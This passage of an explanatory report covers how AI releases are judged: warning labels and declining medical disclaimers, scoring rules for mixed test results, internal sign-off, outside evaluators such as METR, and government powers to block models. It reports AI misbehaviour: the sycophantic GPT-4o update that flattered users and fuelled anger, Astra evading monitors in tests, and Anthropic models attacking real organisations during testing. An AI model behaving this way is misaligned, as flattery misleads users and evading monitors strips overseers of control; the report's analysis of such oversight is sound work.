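People who want more protection can instead use Lockdown Mode, which turns off or limits the features that an attacker could use to extract data. Web browsing, for example, shows only saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI first offered the mode to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June.

Offering both is sensible, but the label leaves a difficult judgment to ordinary users, who are unlikely to know how often these attacks succeed, and OpenAI gives no figure. OpenAI says it will remove a label once safeguards have reduced the risk enough, but it doesn't say what test result would show this. Connecting a work mailbox also puts at risk the messages of colleagues, who never see the label.

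OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* states that the labelled features fall outside the company's standard warranties, so the label protects OpenAI as well as its users.

### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to tell people fairly often that they weren't doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models released from 2022 to 2025 still did so. In early 2025, the researchers gave the models 500 medical questions based on common internet searches and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, submitting each item three times. An answer counted as including a warning only if the model said explicitly that it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

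| Year of the models | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and models from the same year could differ greatly. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%. Still, none of the four new models in 2025 added one to more than 2.1% of its answers, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added none.

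The older disclaimers were not well placed either. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, where a mistake can be fatal.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of images given disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which is still a decline from 2023 but a smaller one than reported.

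The study also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful than a disclaimer because it tells people what to do. The researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any fixed notice that a chat app displays.

Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why the disclaimers had disappeared. Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to give fewer of them, so developers may have thought disclaimers were less necessary. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, who suggests that companies may be trying to win trust and increase usage.

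### Whether warnings change what people do

The loss of disclaimers matters only if they worked. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer on 400 people recruited online. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice wrong about half the time.

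One group saw only the advice, and another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it because the model might not have all the context. The table covers the logic questions where the advice contradicted a participant's first answer.

| | Without the disclaimer | With the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 66% | 71% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| First row divided by second | 1.17 | 1.62 |

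The ratio in the last row shows how well people told good advice from bad. A ratio of 1 would mean they followed both equally often. The improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

If 1,000 people got wrong advice of this kind, the disclaimer would reduce the number who followed it from about 560 to 440. That is a useful reduction for one sentence, but a disclaimer would be a poor substitute for a restriction if the advice could kill the 440 people who still followed it.

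The disclaimer didn't reliably help people tell good advice from bad when they estimated the contents of the jars. Each participant saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer, as it would in most chatbots.

A trial with medical students found no effect from warning them that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Of those who also saw a prominent warning, 15.9% changed their diagnosis, compared with 15.3% of those who didn't. The researchers think the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly make them more cautious.

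The paper's title claims more than this result supports. The 95% interval for the warning's effect on the odds of changing a diagnosis runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning may have halved the odds or more than doubled them. The researchers also made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so a student who followed ChatGPT wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

A warning could even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people, some of whom took disclaimers as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits. This is weak evidence, and the survey's ratings are hard to interpret because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 on a scale of 1 to 5, almost as high as people who saw one.

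People may also doubt a false answer and still accept it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, describes a study in which 77 people worked with a model that gave plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and accepted false statements even after hesitating. The review concludes that warning labels may be a weak safeguard, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026).

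Training doesn't fully protect people from bad advice either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about diagnoses than those offered correct advice. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial didn't measure how much the course helped.

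Giving people sources to check may work better than warning them to be careful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model showed its sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and more on its correct ones.

A disclaimer probably helps a little when it is new to people and they can check the answer themselves. A developer that wants to release a system with a warning instead of a restriction should first test the warning on the people who will see it, as it would test a classifier, and measure how many still make the dangerous mistake.

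### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires warnings for high-risk systems but doesn't let providers rely on them alone. *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to reduce risks through the system's design as far as is technically feasible and, where appropriate, to add controls for risks it can't eliminate. The provider must also inform deployers (the organisations that use the system) and train them where appropriate.

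The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions for use must contain, including:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy that deployers can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it;
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people;
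- the measures that allow people to oversee it.

Once the provider of a system like the pneumonia model knew about the danger to patients with asthma, it would have to describe that danger in the instructions for hospitals. It couldn't warn them about similar patterns that nobody had found or could have foreseen. Because the instructions would go to the hospital, patients would depend on the staff to read and follow them.

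These requirements do not apply yet. The July 2026 regulation set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without the instructions that the Act requires for later systems.

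Since 2 August 2026, providers have had a simpler duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. This disclosure does not cover how the system might go wrong.

Warnings also give companies limited protection from lawsuits. The EU's new directive on defective products covers AI systems, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. According to Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards*, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, because the directive judges a product by the safety the public is entitled to expect. A company that sells an AI agent with a dangerous fault could therefore still be liable for the damage, even if the agent came with a warning.

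## Who decides and how conflicting results are weighed

Most systems do well on some tests and badly on others, so a developer needs a way to turn mixed results into one decision. Who makes that decision also matters, because the people with the most information usually work for the company that wants to sell the system.

### Averages and minimums

The smaller version of Heron, the invented model, can barely break into networks but leaks customers' phone numbers. Suppose its developer scores it from 0 to 100 on four tests, where higher is safer. It gets 95 for low hacking ability, 90 for resisting jailbreaks, 85 for monitorability and 30 for privacy. The table applies three possible rules to these scores.

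| Rule | Heron's result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 70, all tests counting equally | (95 + 90 + 85 + 30) / 4 = 75 | Release |
| Average of at least 70, privacy counting for 40% and the others for 20% each | 0.2 × (95 + 90 + 85) + 0.4 × 30 = 66 | No release |
| At least 50 on every test | Lowest score is 30 | No release |

The main advantage of an average is that a small difference in one score makes only a small difference to the result. If each test has a minimum score of 50, a system that scores 99 on three tests and 49 on the fourth is not released, while one that scores 50 on all four is. Each added minimum also raises the chance of blocking a good system by mistake. If an acceptable system has a 5% chance of failing each test through bad luck, and the failures are independent, it will fail at least one of four tests 19% of the time and at least one of 20 tests 64%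 of the time. A company with 20 minimums will probably set them very low or get used to making exceptions.

The argument for minimums is that a high score on one test can't make up for some failures on another. If Heron gives a customer's phone number to a stranger, its resistance to jailbreaks doesn't help that customer. Averages are also easy to manipulate. If the developer adds a fifth test on which Heron scores 100, the average rises from 75 to 80, although Heron leaks as much as before. Someone also has to choose the weights. In this example that choice decides whether Heron is released, yet there is no obvious reason to count privacy as 25% of the total rather than 40%.

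Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, combines the two rules. The paper scores an AI agent on its behaviour, the instructions and information it works with, its legal compliance, and its owner's ability to control it. It then takes the geometric mean, which for four equally weighted scores is the fourth root of their product. This punishes a low score more than an ordinary average does. Heron would get

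(95 × 90 × 85 × 30)^(1/4) ≈ 68.3,

which is just below the bar of 70. But if Heron had scored 95 on each of the first three tests, the geometric mean would be 71.2 and it would pass with the same 30 for privacy. Bousetouane therefore adds "hard blocks" for things like a critical safety failure. If one applies, the final score can't rise above a cap set just below the level needed for approval. Missing evidence also blocks approval, so a developer can't improve its score by skipping a test.

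Bousetouane works for the company whose software calculates this index, so someone outside the company should check the index's reported success at predicting failures. The structure is still sensible, because a developer should set a few minimum standards for harms that good results elsewhere cannot offset, and use an average, if at all, only to choose between versions that meet those standards.

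### Conflicts over Astra and Fable 5

OpenAI released Astra after finding it better aligned but less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaging the two results could justify that decision, because the gain in alignment could offset the loss in monitorability. A minimum requirement for monitorability might have prevented the release, but OpenAI had not published one.

OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection against a model that misbehaves, and monitoring as an additional layer. It noted that most of its evidence of Astra evading monitors came from tests in which it had told the model to do so. Accepting weaker monitoring can be reasonable if alignment has improved a lot. But monitoring is meant for cases where alignment has failed without anyone noticing, and a better alignment score is little help in judging how bad those cases would be.

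Both rules also treat the monitorability and alignment results as separate, although monitorability affects how far people should trust the alignment score. A better rule would let monitorability determine how much other evidence a developer needs. If a model's reasoning has become less informative, the developer could require more interpretability tests, or more checks of the model's finished work, before accepting a good alignment score. OpenAI drew a similar lesson for its research, writing that Astra's results showed the importance of ways to audit alignment without relying on written reasoning.

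With Fable 5, preventing misuse conflicted with protecting privacy. Anthropic stores all the model's traffic for 30 days, which helps it catch attackers who split a task across many sessions, but the stored traffic also includes confidential requests from honest customers.

Scoring each of these effects and adding up the scores would hide the fact that storing conversations mainly protects potential victims of attacks, while customers lose privacy. Anthropic could reduce this conflict by storing only the conversations that its classifiers flag, but then it would miss the innocent-looking steps that it keeps the data to find. It could instead shorten the storage period for customers whose identity and security it has checked, or limit staff access to records that an automated search has selected. These options probably deserve more effort than deciding exactly how much weight privacy should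 have in a score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to weigh numbers against people's impressions when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by talking to it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't report sycophancy as such, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its pre-launch tests didn't include one for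 sycophancy.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because testers were uneasy about it, but launched it mainly because the trial users had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

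The user trial deserved much less weight than OpenAI gave it. People tend to like flattery, so sycophancy can raise a model's ratings. OpenAI believes something similar happened in training, where the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model. The trial and the training signal therefore shared a weakness, and more trials of the same kind would probably have given equally encouraging results.

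There was no score for sycophancy, so neither an average nor a set of minimums would have helped much. The only warning came from people who couldn't say exactly what bothered them. OpenAI then promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the user trial looks good and the only evidence against launching is indirect measurements or testers' opinions. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

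A company should take testers' unease seriously without giving every tester a permanent veto. A veto based on "it feels off" could block almost anything, since testers disagree and people may dislike a new model merely because they are used to the old one. When several experienced testers are uneasy, the company can delay for a few days, ask for examples and build a test around them. In this case, that would probably have been enough, because OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of looking at how people used the update.

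### Who signs off inside the companies

Someone inside the company still has to decide whether to delay a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group gives advice, but under the 2025 Preparedness Framework the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can reject that advice. A board committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

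Before version 3 of its policy, Anthropic left the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic has since built its process around the Risk Report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers a review that takes place before staff may use a new model, and it includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. At Google, the internal body that judges the safety case makes the decision on a model at a critical level.

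These written arrangements look clearer than those of most competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers often couldn't tell who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better using existing practices. The study covers written policies, and some companies may be more careful in practice. Several have also changed their policies since.

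At all three companies, whoever makes the final decision answers to an organisation that earns money from releases. A board that can reverse a decision helps only if it hears about the problem in time. In the GPT-4o case, less than five days passed between the update reaching its first users and the decision to withdraw it.

### What outside evaluators can see

Companies also invite outsiders to test their models, and how much these testers find depends on what the company lets them see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access.

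| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the company explains | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Very little | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Also see some internal data, such as activations or the probability of each possible word | A substantial amount | A model with a significant jump in ability |
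| 3 | Examine all the internals and train the model further | Nearly everything relevant | A model with much greater abilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

Each level of access can reveal things that the level below would miss. Someone who can only send requests may not be able to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but doesn't show it. An evaluator who can train the model further can try to bring the ability out, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. More access can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and find out how the developer set up its own tests.

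Time also limits what testers can do. The UK's AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations Charnock and colleagues describe take more than 20 working days. A group with only a few days has to use the tests it already has, and those may be too easy for a new model.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and the tasks were not hard enough to find the upper limit of its ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. As models become too capable for outside evaluators' tests, the evaluators depend more on information from the company they are supposed to check.

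The companies have real reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak a weakness in the safeguards or carry one company's methods to another, and supervising visitors takes time from staff who may already be busy with the launch. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly deal with these problems using methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. That seems right for written information. Letting an evaluator train a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests is riskier, and only a few well-protected organisations could do it safely.

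### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six people from METR got company computers, a place to work and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators.

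The terms of METR's work changed a great deal within two months, as the table shows. The first row comes from METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026).

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Ten working days with the model and its visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final text |
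| Review of the risk report on misalignment, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or remove parts, but did neither |
| Assessment of automated AI research, 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could remove non-public information, and removed much of it |

METR wrote the October review without employee-like access because it was agreed before the new arrangement. The review examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August, after its models attacked real organisations during tests, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported. The August report also covered Model 2, an unreleased model stronger than Mythos 5 that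 Anthropic's staff already used heavily.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

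METR agreed, but the most important point is that if the models are safe because they are weak, the conclusion stops holding as they improve. Anthropic had already built a stronger model, so the review gives some support for the summer's releases but very little for the next ones.

METR disagreed more directly about automated AI research. In a May 2026 review, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In August, Anthropic said, with less confidence than before, that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

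The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could disclose the removal and roughly describe what was missing. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models, not what it had seen from current ones. METR's work may have influenced this, but the filing doesn't show that it did.

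Anthropic had a serious reason for the removals, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would add to the risk that METR was assessing. But the removals mean readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doesn't think METR has earned that trust. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

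METR's reviews are a partial answer to the complaint about independence, because an organisation that wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have written them. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR can publish an unfavourable opinion or say that a company withheld something from it, but it can't delay a release.

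### What the law can block

A government could delay a release, but most of the laws and policies now in place give it no clear power to do so.

| Measure | What it asks of a developer | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary government review for up to 30 days before release | No, if the developer declines |
| US export controls | A licence before foreigners get access | Yes, as Fable 5 showed, though lawyers dispute this use |
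| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework | No, but the state can seek fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Criteria for acceptable risk, and no release if the risk is unacceptable | The developer applies the criteria, but the European Commission can step in under the AI Act |
| EU data protection law | A lawful use of personal data | Yes, on privacy grounds |

In early June, President Trump signed the executive order, which set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks before their public release. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported at the end of the month that officials had not finished the framework.

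The government still had a large influence on one release. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it had agreed, at the administration's request, to limit GPT-5.6 Sol at first to customers the administration had approved. There were about 20, and OpenAI didn't name them. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had stayed below the company's risk threshold. OpenAI justified the slow start by citing the model's large gain in ability and the chance of unforeseen risks when people combined it with other tools, but added that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

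The most restrictive part of the release came from a request by the administration, not from a test result or a legal duty. OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But the same administration had forced Fable 5 offline two weeks earlier, and a company that remembers this will probably treat a request almost as an order. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress and co-author of a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were choosing who got the newest model company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

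California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can violate the law, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This usefully turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A commitment to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to violate than a commitment not to release a model that scores above 30%. A $1 million penalty is also unlikely to deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model.

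The EU goes further in its AI Act, which puts duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. Providers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, and those that sign must give their safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The code requires them to set criteria in advance for acceptable risk, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. This is close to a rule of minimums that also obliges the provider to act on the result.

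The provider writes the criteria, so it can define acceptable risk generously and still comply with the code unless the AI Office objects. The code also asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means. Charnock and colleagues defined their three levels of access partly to fill that gap.

The AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. Providers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so this works more like a product recall than a licence. A recall has little effect if the provider has already published the model's weights, because people who downloaded them can keep using them.

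### Whether governments should be able to block a release

In autumn 2026, the US debate moved from voluntary review to legal powers. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

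Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety laws, objected that this set an enormously high bar for the government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the bill stronger in some ways than the main proposal before Congress and weaker in others, and was not sure it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law would be lost. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Amodei also accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws.

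The critics are right that the standard of proof is too high. When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, it had concluded only that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. METR couldn't confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models, and couldn't find the upper limit of Mythos 5's ability. Evidence about a dangerous model is usually this inconclusive before anything has gone wrong. If a government had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it would lose in court with the same evidence that persuaded OpenAI's leaders to slow down.

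The order against Fable 5 is a strong example for those who distrust government power. If the government had needed to convince a judge, it would at least have had to produce its evidence, and Anthropic could have answered it. A broad power to block models could also be used to favour friendly companies, which is close to what Trahan feared in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In November, Amodei proposed a stronger version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on their premises, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules for their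 own benefit.

Sacks has a point about the cost of complying, because embedded evaluators and long assessments take a much larger share of a small company's income than a large one's. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by applying the duties only to the most capable models. The accusation doesn't show that the rules are wrong, because a law that makes everyone wait may benefit the public as well as Anthropic.

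Much of the disagreement comes from applying one standard of proof to every block, although a short pause and a permanent ban need very different evidence. The law could let a government agency hold back a model for, say, 30 days if tests could not rule out a specified danger, and require the agency to state in writing which result would end the pause. To extend the pause, the agency would have to convince a court that the risk was probably serious. Under such a rule, officials could have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June while experts examined the jailbreak, provided they stated which finding would lift the block.

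This would still leave the agency dependent on evaluators with enough access to tell it something the company hadn't. This also wouldn't cover foreign developers that publish their model weights, so the agency would also have to consider marginal risk.
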